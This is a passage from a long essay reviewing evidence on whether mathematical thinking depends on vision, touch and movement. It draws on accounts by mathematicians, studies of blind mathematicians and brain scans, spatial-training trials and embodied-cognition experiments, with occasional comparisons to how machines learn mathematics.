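A more recent account comes from Sims (2018), a mathematician with aphantasia, the inability to form mental images. An estimated 4% of people have weak or no mental imagery, according to Scientific American's *Many people don’t see mental images. The reason offers clues to consciousness*. In *Aphantasia and Mathematical Thinking*, Sims describes himself as broadly a geometer. When he looks away from a page of his work he sees nothing, but he knows what was in the diagram and can imagine the effect of changing it. He compares this to his father's darkroom, where he always knew where to reach for a roll of film he had never seen on the bench. He suspects that being free of the detail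 of images helps him think abstractly.

Sims finds his lack of mental images a handicap in algebra because he can't look back at earlier lines of a calculation in his head, so he always wants a pen at hand. His son Aidan, also a mathematician, does have mental images, and says that when he proves something, almost all his reasoning involves looking at one and then translating it into a formal argument. Both lean towards geometry.

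Sims may not be unusual. In Aphantasia Network's *When Mental Images Get in the Way*, two researchers from Lyon recall that mathematicians often approached them at conferences to say they thought they had aphantasia and that it shaped how they reasoned. These mathematicians selected themselves, so their reports don't show whether aphantasia is more common among mathematicians than among other people. Sims can still imagine reaching out to things and moving them, makes furniture without drawing plans, and dreams in vivid colour. His case is evidence against the need for deliberate visual images, but he may rely on touch and movement instead, so it doesn't show that people can do mathematics without bodily intuition.

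### Many faculties, and the work before the theorem

The geometer William Thurston thought it a mistake to look for a single faculty behind mathematics. Thurston (1993), in *On proof and progress in mathematics*, lists six that people use:

- language, which includes the language of symbols
- vision, the sense of space and the sense of movement
- logic and deduction
- intuition, association and metaphor
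- trained responses, such as the routine for long multiplication
- a feeling for processes that unfold in time

Thurston's main example is the derivative, which measures how fast a function changes. For the function x², the symbolic rule gives a derivative of 2x, which is 6 at x = 3. One can also think of 6 as the slope of the line that touches the graph at that point, or as the speed at 3 seconds of an object that travels t² metres in the first t seconds. Another way is to think of the derivative as a tool for approximating small changes. Moving x from 3 to 3.01 raises x² by 0.0601, which is close to 6 × 0.01. Thurston lists seven such conceptions and remembers putting a good deal of effort into reconciling each new one with the others.

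A learner that knew only the symbolic rule would also get 6. It might miss what each conception suggests trying next, since a problem that looks hopeless as a formula can be easy as a question about speed. Only a few of the seven conceptions come from space or movement, though, and Thurston does not say which of them led him to his discoveries.

Some of Thurston's remarks do suggest a role for the body. He reports that people think more effectively about spatial structures large enough to move around in than about small objects in the hand. He also warns that detailed pictures, like words and logic, can get in the way of intuition. Until someone tests these observations experimentally, they mainly describe how Thurston worked. *As Thurston Says* contrasts his much-quoted essay with the views of equally distinguished mathematicians who use computers in their research, and argues against treating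 isolated quotations as evidence of how mathematicians usually work.

David Bessis, a mathematician who left research to found a machine-learning company, goes further than Thurston in *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026) and treats theorems almost as by-products. He describes one of his best results, Theorem 0.5 of a paper he never submitted to a journal. Once he had the right definitions, the theorem was easy to state and took only a few pages to prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it ought to be true and finding concepts that made it easy to express. He later made his reputation by using one of the paper's definitions to settle a well-known conjecture in his field. He calls the David who solved the conjecture "a social parasite of the much better mathematician" who wrote the definitions.

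If Bessis is right, the number of theorems an AI system proves is a poor measure of the most valuable part of a mathematician's work. A better measure would be whether other people adopt the definitions it introduces. But his account gives only limited support to the idea that mathematicians rely on bodily intuition, because he never says that his sense of the missing theorem came from seeing, touching or moving anything. He also grants that research isn't always like this. Theorems still matter on his account, since the conjecture he solved is one of the best reasons to believe that the definition was good.

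### What such reports can establish

One mathematician's report can refute a claim about all mathematicians. If Hermite found his results without picturing anything, then discovery does not require pictures. But such reports cannot show that discovery is possible without a body, because everyone who has written one had a body. Even the blind geometers mentioned in *On the role of visual experience in mathematical development* (Amalric, Denghien and Dehaene, 2018) could touch things and move around.

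Most accounts date from long after the event. A loud noise once woke Hadamard, and the solution to a problem he had long been working on came to him as he woke. About fifty years later, he described the diagram he associated with this work and conceded that such memories "are not quite reliable". He also knew that watching oneself think may disturb the thinking, but he believed the risk was smaller for discovery than for other mental processes.

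Nearly all of these reports also come from people who succeeded. Hadamard criticised the journal's questionnaire because it did not ask about failures. *Mathematicians on Creativity*, which revived part of his inquiry in 2002, surveyed winners of major prizes and members of leading academies, and describes its sample as "the tail end of a distribution". Its questions covered chance, sudden insight and work habits, but not mental images. If 90 out of 100 prize-winners reported working with pictures, but so did 90 out of 100 people who had tried research and given up, we would learn little from the prize-winners' reports.

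It is also hard to tell whether a mental image produced an answer or only accompanied it. Someone who rotates a shape in the mind and gets the right answer naturally credits the image. Aphantasia Network's *The Notorious Question* calls this the visualizer's fallacy and finds that it rests on two unsupported assumptions: that seeing the image produced the answer, and that no other method would have worked. The image might instead be a by-product of an unconscious calculation, which someone like Sims might do without seeing anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Visual Thinking in Mathematics* observes that people almost always combine visual thinking about mathematics with other kinds of thinking, which makes introspection especially poor at settling the question.

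A feeling of certainty does not show that an intuition is correct. As he stepped onto a bus, Poincaré realised that the transformations he had used to define a new class of functions were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry, which drops Euclid's rule about parallel lines. He felt perfectly certain before he had checked anything, and he was right. But he had begun the same research by spending two weeks trying to prove that no such functions could exist. Sims also reports moments of complete certainty, but says the certainty is "frequently misplaced".

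### A curve with no tangent

Intuition is easier to assess where a proof has since settled the question. For example, we expect a curve drawn without lifting the pencil to have a tangent everywhere except perhaps at a few corners. Poincaré says that earlier mathematicians would have called this evident. But in 1872 Weierstrass presented a continuous curve that has no tangent at any point.

He built it by adding waves:

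W(x) = cos(πx) + a·cos(bπx) + a²·cos(b²πx) + a³·cos(b³πx) + …

If a = 1/2 and b = 13, each wave is half as high as the one before and one-thirteenth as wide. The heights shrink so quickly that all the waves after the tenth together can raise or lower the curve by at most 1/512. The sum therefore converges to a curve without jumps.

Each wave is 6.5 times as steep as the last, because it is half as high and one-thirteenth as wide. The steepest slopes of the first four waves are about 3, 20, 133 and 863. Magnifying the curve therefore reveals steeper and steeper waves, whereas an ordinary curve would look straighter.

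Steep waves could still cancel one another out. Weierstrass prevented this by requiring b to be an odd whole number and a × b to be greater than 1 + 3π/2, which is about 5.71 (here a × b is 6.5). For any point on the curve, he could then choose points closer and closer to it on both sides, so that the straight lines joining them to it get steeper without limit. The lines on the left slope the opposite way from those on the right, so no single line can be the tangent at that point.

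Poincaré attributed the mistake to our inability to imagine a line without width. We picture the curve and its tangent as two thin bands, which can always overlap a little without crossing, and we take that overlap for contact. Hadamard thought that memories of lines we have seen might also mislead us about lines without width.

Some claims that seem just as obvious are true. For example, a closed curve that never crosses itself divides the plane into exactly two regions, an inside and an outside. This is Jordan's theorem, and it is surprisingly hard to prove. Hadamard published a simplified proof of one half of it, and says he kept a very twisted curve in mind the whole time he worked. But he also knew that he could restate each step in numbers alone, and he would not have counted the argument as a proof if he couldn't.

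A picture can even hide a gap in the argument for a true result. Poincaré's example is a theorem called Dirichlet's principle. Mathematicians had reasoned that because a certain quantity can never reach zero, it must have a smallest value. This does not follow, because the numbers 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ... never reach zero and none of them is the smallest. But anyone who thinks of the quantity as the energy of an electric field expects the field to settle into equilibrium, and is unlikely to notice the missing step. By Poincaré's time there were rigorous but very long proofs.

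### A ball that outgrows its box

The example of the balls in the corners of a cube shows where a spatial intuition stops being right. Let each of the cube's n coordinates run from −2 to 2. The 2ⁿ corner balls of radius 1 then have their centres at the points whose coordinates are all 1 or −1. By Pythagoras's theorem, each of these centres is √(1² + … + 1²) = √n from the cube's centre, so the middle ball that touches all the corner balls has radius √n − 1.

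| Dimensions (n) | Corner balls | Radius of the middle ball | Where it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.41 | Well inside the cube |
| 3 | 8 | 0.73 | Well inside the cube |
| 4 | 16 | 1 | Inside, and as big as a corner ball |
| 9 | 512 | 2 | Touches every face |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2.16 | Sticks out through every face |

The same theorem shows how the middle ball can extend outside the cube, which seems impossible when 1,024 other balls surround it. The middle of one face is the point (2, 0, …, 0), and the nearest corner balls have centres such as (1, 1, …, 1). These two points are also √n apart, because they differ by 1 in each of the n coordinates. The middle of the face is therefore √n − 1 away from the surface of the nearest corner ball. This gap is 0.41 in two dimensions and 2.16 in ten, which is more than the whole width of a corner ball. In ten dimensions, the middle ball touches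 the corner balls well inside the cube, at points where every coordinate is 0.68 or −0.68, and extends out through the middles of the faces, where no corner ball blocks it.

Someone who answered from the three-dimensional picture alone would always say that the middle ball stays within the cube. This is correct in dimensions two to nine and wrong from ten upwards. If a test used two and three dimensions as its familiar cases and ten to nineteen as its unfamiliar ones, this person would score 100 on the familiar cases and 0 on the unfamiliar ones, so the generalization gap G would be 100 points. Someone who used the formula √n − 1 would have no gap.

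Bodily intuition therefore has a generalization gap too. People learn it from visible lines and three-dimensional objects, and it can fail on problems far from those cases. Examples like these cannot show how often it fails, because mathematicians remember the surprising failures but not the many times a three-dimensional picture gave the right answer in ten dimensions. Working mathematicians also check their pictures by calculation, as Hadamard did, so their gap is presumably much smaller than that of someone who always answers from the picture. A test of whether competence without bodily intuition generalizes worse has to measure how far scores fall on unfamiliar problems for people as well as for machines.

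## Blind mathematicians and brain scans

Sighted mathematicians who say they saw an answer cannot tell whether they would have reached it without sight. Blindness provides a natural experiment because some people learn mathematics without seeing. If advanced mathematics required sight, nobody blind from birth could master it. Brain scans of blind and sighted mathematicians should also differ if sight shapes how the brain handles mathematics.

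### Working by touch and memory

Nicholas Saunderson (1682–1739) lost his sight to smallpox in his first year. Cambridge refused to admit him as a student, but he later held Newton's former professorship there and lectured on optics. He calculated on a board with holes and pegs, and made geometric figures by winding string around the pegs of another board, according to Science Buddies' *STEM is for Everyone*.

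Lev Pontryagin went blind at 14 after an accident and became a leading figure in topology, the study of properties that shapes keep when they bend and stretch. According to *The World of Blind Mathematicians* in Notices of the AMS, his mother, who knew no mathematics, read scientific works aloud to him and described the symbols by how they looked. She called ∩ "tails down" and ⊂ "tails right".

Bernard Morin, blind by the age of six, became known for showing how to turn a sphere inside out. If a hollow ball is red outside and blue inside, the task is to bring the blue side out without tearing, creasing or pinching the surface. Unlike real rubber, the surface may pass through itself. Pushing the top down through the bottom nearly works, but it leaves a loop around the middle that tightens into a crease.

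The same task is impossible for a circle in a plane. Someone who walks once anticlockwise around a circle turns left by 360 degrees in total. If the circle were inside out, the same walk would turn them right by 360 degrees. As long as the curve has no creases, the total can change only gradually, but it must be a whole number of full turns on any closed path, so it cannot change at all. In 1959 Stephen Smale proved a theorem which implies that the task is possible for a sphere, contrary to what anyone reasoning from circles would expect.

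Smale's proof seemed too complicated to turn into an actual sequence of shapes. Arnold Shapiro found a sequence in the early 1960s but never published it. He explained it to Morin, who was already developing similar ideas. Morin presented a complete sequence in 1967. He had modelled the intermediate stages in clay, by touch alone, so that a sighted colleague could draw them on the blackboard.

These careers show that people can do outstanding geometry while blind, but they are weaker evidence that people can do it without ever having seen. Pontryagin could see until he was 14, and Morin remembered a kaleidoscope and a landscape painting from his childhood. Saunderson was probably the only one with no visual memories.

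Emmanuel Giroux, a geometer blind since the age of eleven, says that most blind mathematicians work in geometry. His explanation is that long calculations are hard to keep track of in Braille, because the person writing has to turn the sheet over to read the holes punched in it, whereas a geometrical idea is compact enough to hold in the mind. Lawrence Baggett, blind since the age of five, works on analysis, the branch of mathematics that grew out of calculus. He says he was never very good at geometry, and doubts that sight would help anyone visualise a four-dimensional sphere.

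### Scans of sighted mathematicians

Functional MRI tracks changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of which parts of the brain are working harder. In *Origins of the brain networks for advanced mathematics in expert mathematicians*, Amalric and Dehaene (2016) used it to scan 15 professional mathematicians and 15 academics of equal standing without mathematical training. The participants listened to statements and had four seconds to think about each one before pressing a button for true, false or meaningless. Some statements were about algebra, analysis, geometry or topology, and the rest were about general knowledge.

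One of the false statements was that some infinite group has only finitely many subgroups. A group is a collection whose members one can combine and separate again, such as the positive and negative whole numbers under addition. A subgroup is a group inside it, such as the even numbers. Combining any member with itself repeatedly generates a subgroup. If one of these subgroups is infinite, it contains infinitely many others, just as the whole numbers contain the multiples of 2, of 3 and so on. If they are all finite, it takes infinitely many of them to cover an infinite group. The argument needs no picture, but four seconds is very little time to work it out, so the test probably measured trained judgement more than proof.

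The mathematicians judged 63% of the mathematical statements and 65% of the general-knowledge statements correctly. The other academics judged 64% of the general-knowledge statements correctly but only 37% of the mathematical ones, close to the 33% expected from guessing. In the mathematicians, all four fields of mathematics activated the same network, which includes the intraparietal sulcus (a groove towards the top and back of the brain on each side) and parts of the frontal and lower temporal lobes. These areas also respond to numbers and simple sums, and they overlap little with the areas that handle language. Easy mathematics activated the network more than hard general knowledge did, so difficulty does not explain the pattern.

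This fits the reports of mathematicians and physicists, Einstein among them, who said they did not think in words, but it does not show that they needed experience of space. The intraparietal sulcus also takes part in spatial tasks, but a region can serve two skills without one having developed from the other. Daniel Ansari, a neuroscientist quoted in Scientific American's *How Does a Mathematician's Brain Differ from That of a Mere Mortal?*, points out that nobody yet knows whether expertise changes the way people do arithmetic or whether arithmetic lays the foundation for expertise. The scans also do not show whether a machine can learn mathematics from text, since a machine need not divide up its work as a brain does.

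### Three blind mathematicians

Amalric and colleagues then gave the same test to three blind men with advanced mathematical training. A, who lost his sight gradually between the ages of 3 and 10, teaches at a leading French university. He did his school mathematics in his head because mathematical Braille was poorly suited to it. B went blind at 11 and is known for a breakthrough in contact geometry. C was born without eyes, wrote a doctoral thesis on a formal theory of computation and works as a research engineer.

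A second test used simpler statements, such as the claim that any equilateral triangle can be divided into two right triangles. Participants had 2.5 seconds to judge each one true or false. Fourteen sighted mathematicians took this test, including five who had taken the first. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | Hard mathematics | General knowledge (first test) | Easier geometry | Easier complex numbers |
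|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, blind by 10 | 66.7 | 62.5 | 100 | 75 |
| B, blind at 11 | 78.6 | 73.3 | 87.5 | 80 |
| C, blind from birth | 44.4 | 64.3 | 83.3 | 50 |
| Sighted average | 63 | 65 | 79.9 | 80.6 |
| Guessing | 33.3 | 33.3 | 50 | 50 |

All three blind men scored above the sighted average in geometry, the field where one would most expect blindness to hurt. On the hard mathematics they averaged 63.2%, almost exactly the same as the sighted group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

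But three people cannot establish that blind and sighted mathematicians are equally good. If someone who scored 80% had taken C's place, the blind average would have been 75%. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the three scores alone, runs from about 20% to over 100%, so blind mathematicians could be much worse or much better than sighted ones. C matters most because he was the only one who had never seen anything, and he did worst on the hard statements. He had also had less mathematical training than the other two, which may fully explain his low score on them.

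The scans are more informative, because a single brain can show that a certain organisation is possible. A and B used the same main network as the sighted mathematicians in both tests. C showed little activity during the hard statements, but during the easier ones his scans closely resembled those of the sighted group. His scans are good evidence that the network can develop without sight. But Amalric and colleagues go too far when they conclude that their results "refute the hypothesis of a link between mathematical expertise and visual experience". Sight could still make mathematics easier to learn, and the study tested only adults who had already succeeded at it.

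All three blind men also showed activity in the occipital cortex, the region at the back of the brain that normally processes vision. Amalric and colleagues consider three explanations:

- The men were forming mental images. A, who had the most occipital activity, often reported imagery. But sighted mathematicians also report imagery, and they showed no such activity.
- The brain had adapted its maps of the visual field to a related job, such as handling shapes and diagrams.
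- The region had taken on entirely new work. In people blind from birth it also responds to spoken sentences, which have little to do with shapes.

The study cannot show which of these explanations is right. If it is the first or second, these men may have relied on something quite like sight even though they received no input from their eyes.

### Arithmetic and shapes without sight

Studies of everyday arithmetic have larger groups. *Précis of Preservation and plasticity in the neural basis of numerical thinking* (Kanjlia, 2020) describes a 2016 experiment in which Kanjlia and her colleagues scanned 17 people blind from birth and 19 blindfolded sighted people. Participants heard two equations, such as 7 − 2 = x and 5 − 3 = x, and decided whether x was the same in both. For comparison, they also decided whether two sentences had the same meaning. In both groups, the intraparietal sulcus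 responded more to equations than to sentences, and more to harder equations than to easy ones. Part of the occipital cortex showed the same pattern, but only in the blind group.

Medical Xpress (2016) reports that the blind participants who did best also had more activity in that cortex, though blind participants as a group did no better than sighted ones. The extra activity might have helped them, or people who are good at sums might use more of the brain when doing them. Among the three mathematicians, however, B scored higher than A with less occipital activity.

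Outside the scanner, Kanjlia also tested 24 people blind from birth and 15 sighted people of similar age and education. The blind group solved 67% of timed subtraction problems and the sighted group 60%. On division the scores were 30% and 33%. The two groups were about equally good at judging which of two rapid series of tones had more tones in it. This sample is stronger evidence than three people, but the estimate is still imprecise. The 95% interval for the subtraction difference runs from about 9 points in favour of the sighted to 25 points in favour of the blind, so a large handicap is unlikely but a small one is possible.

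Even a brain area that seems to specialise in the look of digits can develop without sight. Abboud, Maidenbaum and colleagues (2015), in *A number-form area in the blind*, trained nine blind people to recognise shapes that a device had turned into music. The area was more active when participants treated the shapes I, V and X as Roman numerals than when they treated the same sounds as letters or named the shapes' colours.

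For geometry, the best comparison uses touch. *The role of education and visual experience in geometric intuition*, a 2024 lecture by Dehaene, describes two studies from 2021 in which people blind from birth felt sets of shapes and picked the odd one out. Heimler and colleagues found that 11 blind adults readily used parallel lines and right angles but had trouble with symmetry and complex spatial transformations. Marlair and colleagues found that blind people did about as well as sighted people who also had to use touch, and worse than sighted people who could look. A lifetime of seeing gave little advantage to people who had to feel the shapes, so the advantage of sight seems to have come from looking at them during the test.

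But blind people may reach the same scores in a different way. Most people respond faster to small numbers with the left hand and to large numbers with the right. According to the science magazine Nautilus, when Olivier Collignon and his colleagues asked people to cross their hands, sighted people still linked small numbers to the left side of space, where the right hand now was. Blind people instead linked them to the left hand. In another experiment by Collignon's group, blind people matched sighted people on simple sums and beat them on sums that involve carrying, such as 45 + 8.

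*Altered grid-like coding in early blind people* (Sigismondi, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found that the brains of blind and sighted people map space differently. Nineteen people who had gone blind before the age of five and 19 sighted people imagined walking across a clock face from one number to another. Both groups were over 90% accurate at saying whether a third number lay to their left or right. In the sighted group, activity in one memory region rose and fell with every 60 degrees of imagined walking direction, a sign of a map built on hexagons. The blind group showed a 90-degree pattern instead, as if their map were built on squares. The study found no difference between the groups in arithmetic.

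*Early visual deprivation disrupts the mental representation of numbers* is less favourable. It reports an altered sense of number in visually impaired children, though this is compatible with normal arithmetic scores. None of these experiments measured the generalization gap. Amalric and colleagues came closest by comparing easier and harder statements. The blind and sighted averages both fell from 78.6% on the easier statements to about 63% on the harder ones. This comparison doesn't measure the gap because even a hard statement about groups covers familiar material for someone who has studied groups for years.

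### People who can hardly move

A blind geometer is a poor human counterpart of a model trained only on symbols, because blind people still touch things, move about and find their way. All this evidence therefore concerns only the lack of sight. Dehaene recounts a 1981 experiment by Landau, Gleitman and Spelke with a two-and-a-half-year-old girl who had been blind from birth. After they walked her between her mother and other landmarks in a room, she could find her way from one landmark to another, a small example of generalizing to new routes from the experience of walking. Morin, too, attributed his spatial imagination to touch: "You act on objects with your hands, not with your eyes."

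A better counterpart would be someone who had never been able to handle objects or move around. The nearest studies concern spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that weakens the muscles. Children with type 1, the most severe common form, never sit without support, and those with type 2 sit but never walk. The largest study tested 96 people aged 6 to 18, 76 of whom had one of these two types. The tests included arithmetic, and the results were normal or better, according to the review *Cognitive performance of children with spinal muscular atrophy*. But 128 of the 261 patients the researchers identified had died, most of them with type 1, so the study largely missed the most severe cases.

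Zappa, LoMauro and colleagues (2021), in *Intellectual abilities, language comprehension, speech, and motor function in children*, did test such children. An examiner pointed to each option for the missing piece of a pattern, and 22 children with type 1 signalled yes or no, some with their eyes. Their median IQ was 120. However, the test measured visual reasoning, and the study excluded children who had no reliable way to signal.

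Spinal muscular atrophy (SMA) may also affect cognition independently of the lack of movement experience. Institut de Myologie's *Cognitive problems are common in children with SMA* reports cognitive problems in 11 of 20 children with type 1 who had received early treatment. A low mathematics score in a child with SMA would therefore not show that movement is necessary for learning mathematics.

Only one small study looks closely at how such children think about numbers. *Neuromuscular Diseases Affect Number Representation and Processing* (Schmidt, Felisatti et al., 2021) compared eight children with SMA and eight with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, who learn to walk and later lose the ability. People usually associate larger numbers with right and up, and the Duchenne group did too. The SMA group had no left–right association and associated larger numbers with down. Early movement may influence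 how children picture numbers, but the SMA group was also almost two years younger on average, and these associations change with age. The study leaves open whether the difference matters for arithmetic.

Movement seems to help with some spatial skills. Chen and Monroy (2026), in *Moving, Seeing, Hearing, Smelling and Tasting*, cite an experiment in which babies who practised moving around in a wheeled walker got better at telling an object from its mirror image. Yet Schmidt and colleagues cite another in which toddlers with SMA made fewer mistakes than healthy children when searching for something in one of three places. There seems to be no study of advanced mathematics in people with severe motor impairment from birth. Even children with SMA can see, hear and feel, and other people carry them around.

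### People without mental images

Aphantasia removes less than blindness does, but many mathematicians say they rely on the visual imagery it takes away. There is again little direct evidence on mathematics. A survey by the University of Exeter found that more than 20% of 2,000 people with little or no visual imagery worked in science, computing or mathematics. This shows only that such careers are open to them, because the figure combines three fields and doesn't measure how well anyone did.

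Mental rotation is the best-studied related skill. *What Is Mental Imagery Good For?* discusses a 2022 experiment by Pounder and colleagues in which people with aphantasia rotated shapes as accurately as others but took up to about 25% longer. Their response times also rose steadily with the angle, as they do in people who say they watch the shape turn. People with aphantasia may therefore be doing something like rotation without being aware of any picture.

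## Trials that teach people mathematics through space and movement

Researchers can't randomly assign people to be blind or to lack mental images, so differences between these people and others always have several possible causes. Teaching trials can avoid this problem because researchers randomly choose which learners get extra practice with shapes or movements, then check whether those learners improve more at mathematics than the rest.

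### Why a correlation is not enough

Children who do well on spatial tests tend to do well in mathematics too. *First demonstration of effective spatial training for near transfer to spatial performance* cites a study in which a spatial assembly test at age three predicted 27% of the variation in mathematical problem solving at age five. This is a correlation of about 0.52 (the square root of 0.27).

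A third ability could produce that correlation on its own. If general reasoning correlates at 0.72 with both spatial and mathematics scores, and neither skill affects the other, the two sets of scores will still correlate at 0.72 × 0.72, or about 0.52. Mathematics lessons could also improve spatial skill, because they give children practice with graphs and diagrams.

*Examining the relations between spatial skills and mathematical performance* (Atit, Power and colleagues) combined many studies of this link, and UC Riverside (2021) reports that it found the link at all grade levels. According to *Spatial thinking as the missing piece in mathematics curricula* (Gilligan-Lee, Hawes and Mix, 2022), the link remains after researchers adjust for general reasoning. But researchers can adjust only for what they have measured, and tests measure reasoning imperfectly. Random assignment balances the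 groups, on average, even for abilities nobody measured.

### Spatial training

The same three researchers pooled 29 controlled studies of spatial training, with 3,765 participants. After training, the trained groups scored an average of 0.28 standard deviations higher in mathematics than the control groups (the standard deviation measures how widely scores spread). The standard error was 0.07, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.14 to 0.42.

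If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.28 would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. A randomly chosen trained pupil would outscore a randomly chosen untrained one about 58 times in 100. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues note that the average effect is 0.16 in randomized trials in education, and only 0.06 in trials of mathematics teaching. They acknowledge that this comparison may overstate the benefit of spatial training, partly because researchers wrote some of the mathematics tests themselves.

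The pooled studies showed no significant sign of publication bias, the tendency for successful studies to be published more often than unsuccessful ones, but with 29 studies a moderate bias could go undetected. Individual trials also have flaws. What Works Clearinghouse's *Effects of Spatial Training on Mathematics in First and Sixth Grade Children* (2026), a US government review of a trial with 83 pupils, accepts the trial's results only with reservations because the random assignment was compromised.

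Training with physical objects such as blocks worked better than training on a computer. Participants were aged 3 to 20, and older ones gained more than younger ones. Longer courses did no better than short ones. These comparisons are between studies, so part of the advantage of physical objects may come from something else, such as more help from a teacher. Still, *Teacher Delivered Block Construction Training Improves Children's Mathematics Performance* (2025) found a benefit from block building in ordinary classrooms.

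It is less clear why the training works. If better spatial skill improves mathematics, studies with larger spatial gains should also have larger mathematical gains. The meta-analysis found no such pattern, although spatial skill rose by 0.49 standard deviations on average. In *Spatial visualization supports students math*, a randomized trial, pupils who did only digital spatial training improved at mathematics, but their spatial results were mixed. The comparison group had its usual lessons, so the novelty of the training might explain part of the gain.

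PsyPost's *A massive psychology study has found that spatial cognition training can enhance* (2022) describes a trial that avoided this problem by giving every child training through an app. PsyPost reports that the activities were identical for 70% of the time and differed between five groups for the rest. Children who spent more of the remaining time practising holding visual information in mind improved more at mathematics than those who spent more of it rotating shapes. The researchers concluded that the crucial part of spatial training is "maintaining a spatial representation, rather than manipulating it". But extra practice at non-verbal reasoning also improved mathematics more than rotation did, so the benefit may not be specifically spatial.

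The benefit of rotation practice has also been hard to reproduce. *Spatial Visualization Supports Students’ Math* describes the first published experiment, in which 40 minutes of practice helped children aged six to eight with problems such as 4 + __ = 7. One suggested reason was that they had become better at rearranging an equation into a more familiar form. In a later study, children who practised on a computer for about five hours over six weeks got better at rotating flat shapes but not at mathematics.

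Children who received spatial training practised one skill and were tested on another, so any gain in mathematics is in one sense a gain on problems unlike those they practised. The gains were smaller when the mathematics had less in common with the training. But the trials compare trained and untrained pupils on the same test, which does not measure a generalization gap. If training raises scores from 60 to 65 on familiar problems and from 40 to 45 on unfamiliar ones, pupils have improved on both, but the gap G between the two is still 20 points.

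### Moving before proving

An experiment on movement and proof allows a rough estimate of the gap. In *Actions speak louder with words*, Nathan, Walkington and colleagues (2014) asked 120 undergraduates to justify the claim that any two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and to work out which way the last gear in a chain turns, given the direction of the first.

Before the triangle problem, some students touched pairs of dots on a whiteboard with both hands at once, so that their arms and the board formed a triangle. The triangle flattened as the dots got farther apart, until the students' chests met the board and they could no longer reach both dots. Other students touched the same dots with one hand at a time. Before the gear problem, some students tapped left and right in turn, matching the way neighbouring gears turn in opposite directions, while others kept tapping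 one spot.

Each problem had a follow-up. Students had to judge whether any three sides of a quadrilateral are together longer than the fourth, and whether 11 gears in a closed ring can turn. (They can't, because touching gears must turn in opposite directions, and gears 1 and 11 touch but would have to turn the same way.) The table gives the percentage of students who succeeded, leaving out a third group that received a verbal prompt.

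| | Irrelevant movements: first problem → follow-up | Relevant movements: first problem → follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle, key insight | 83 → 73 | 92 → 95 |
| Gears, key insight | 55 → 53 | 70 → 63 |
| Triangle, valid proof | 40 → 45 | 50 → 58 |
| Gears, valid proof | 45 → 43 | 43 → 55 |

Making relevant movements roughly tripled students' odds of reaching the key insight on the first problems and also helped them reach it on the follow-ups. It made no significant difference to whether they produced valid proofs on either. The standard for the insight was also low in the triangle problem, where students only had to say that the claim was true.

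If we treat the first problems as familiar and the follow-ups as unfamiliar, the change in scores favours relevant movements in three of the four rows. For example, the score for the triangle insight fell by 10 points after irrelevant movements and rose by 3 after relevant ones. But each percentage comes from only about 40 students, so the margin of error is up to 15 points either way. The follow-ups were also similar to the first problems, so even a clear result would be weak evidence about problems that need a new idea.

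Telling students that their movements were relevant hurt their proofs on one problem and helped on another. Forty students had made relevant movements before the gear problem without any prompt. When the researchers later told them that the movements were relevant and asked for another justification, seven replaced a valid proof with an invalid one, and none replaced an invalid proof with a valid one. Some had concentrated on the side-to-side motion of their hands and overlooked the difference between odd and even numbers of gears. On the triangle problem, after the same kind of hint, ten students gained a valid proof and three lost one. *Grounded and embodied mathematical cognition* (Nathan and Walkington, 2017) proposes that action alone can lead to an insight, but that a valid proof also needs language to express what is true in general.

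A follow-up by Walkington, Nathan and colleagues (2022), *The Effect of Cognitive Relevance of Directed Actions on Mathematical Reasoning*, cast doubt on the insight result as well. In it, 85 high-school students each judged eight geometry claims while playing a video game that made them move. Relevant movements had no significant overall effect on snap judgements, insights or proofs. The estimated odds of an insight after relevant movements were 0.73 times those after irrelevant ones (95% interval about 0.49 to 1.11), so a threefold increase like the earlier one is very unlikely in this setting.

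Relevant movements were associated with better proofs among students who gestured while explaining their reasoning. But the researchers thought of this hypothesis only after their original ones had failed. The students also chose whether to gesture, so those who understood a claim may simply have gestured more. In an earlier experiment, Walkington and other colleagues restrained students' hands with oven mitts and found no reliable effect on their geometry proofs. This also suggests that gestures can be a by-product of good reasoning.

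When movement does help with new problems, the helpful part may be quite abstract. Walkington and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment by Novack and others on equations whose two sides must balance, such as 3 + 4 + 5 = __ + 5. Children who performed concrete actions understood the principle poorly, while those who learned a schematic gesture that left out the details of any one problem were best at applying it to new problems. The advantage of blocks in the meta-analysis may therefore not extend to problems very different from the practised ones.

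Students may benefit from predicting movements without performing them. *Action Predictions Facilitate Embodied Geometric Reasoning* (2025) reports an experiment that varied whether 127 undergraduates predicted relevant movements and whether they performed them. Making predictions improved their performance on geometry proofs. However, these students could draw on a lifetime of movement.

### Two effects that failed to replicate

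Some theories of the body's role go well beyond teaching and hold that abstract thought routinely uses the brain's systems for perception and movement. Two well-known laboratory effects seemed to support this idea, but large groups of laboratories later failed to reproduce them.

In an experiment that Fischer and colleagues published in 2003, participants saw the digit 1, 2, 8 or 9 in the middle of a screen, then pressed a key as soon as a circle appeared on the left or right. The digit did not predict the side, but people noticed circles on the left faster after small digits and circles on the right faster after large ones, by up to 23 milliseconds. They always pressed the same key, so a habit of answering with the left or right hand could not explain the effect. Numbers themselves seemed to have positions on a mental line.

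That experiment had ten participants. Colling, Szűcs and colleagues repeated it with 1,105 people in 17 laboratories (*Registered Replication Report on Fischer, Castel, Dodd, and Pratt (2003)*, 2020). The average effects at the four delays between digit and circle ranged from −0.05 to 1.06 milliseconds. Individual results went in the predicted direction half the time, as they would by chance.

Colling and colleagues stress that this does not refute the mental number line, though it removes a particularly strong piece of evidence for it. The association of small numbers with the left hand and large ones with the right still appears robust, but it has other possible explanations. After people memorised a list of fruit and vegetables in order, they responded faster to early items with the left hand and to later items with the right. The effect may therefore come from how people hold any sequence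 in memory.

The second effect concerns language. Glenberg and Kaschak reported in 2002 that people judging whether a sentence makes sense respond faster when they move their hand in the direction the sentence describes. For "Art handed you the pen", moving the hand towards the body would be faster than moving it away. Researchers took this difference, about 9% of the response time, as a sign that people understand a sentence partly by simulating the action it describes.

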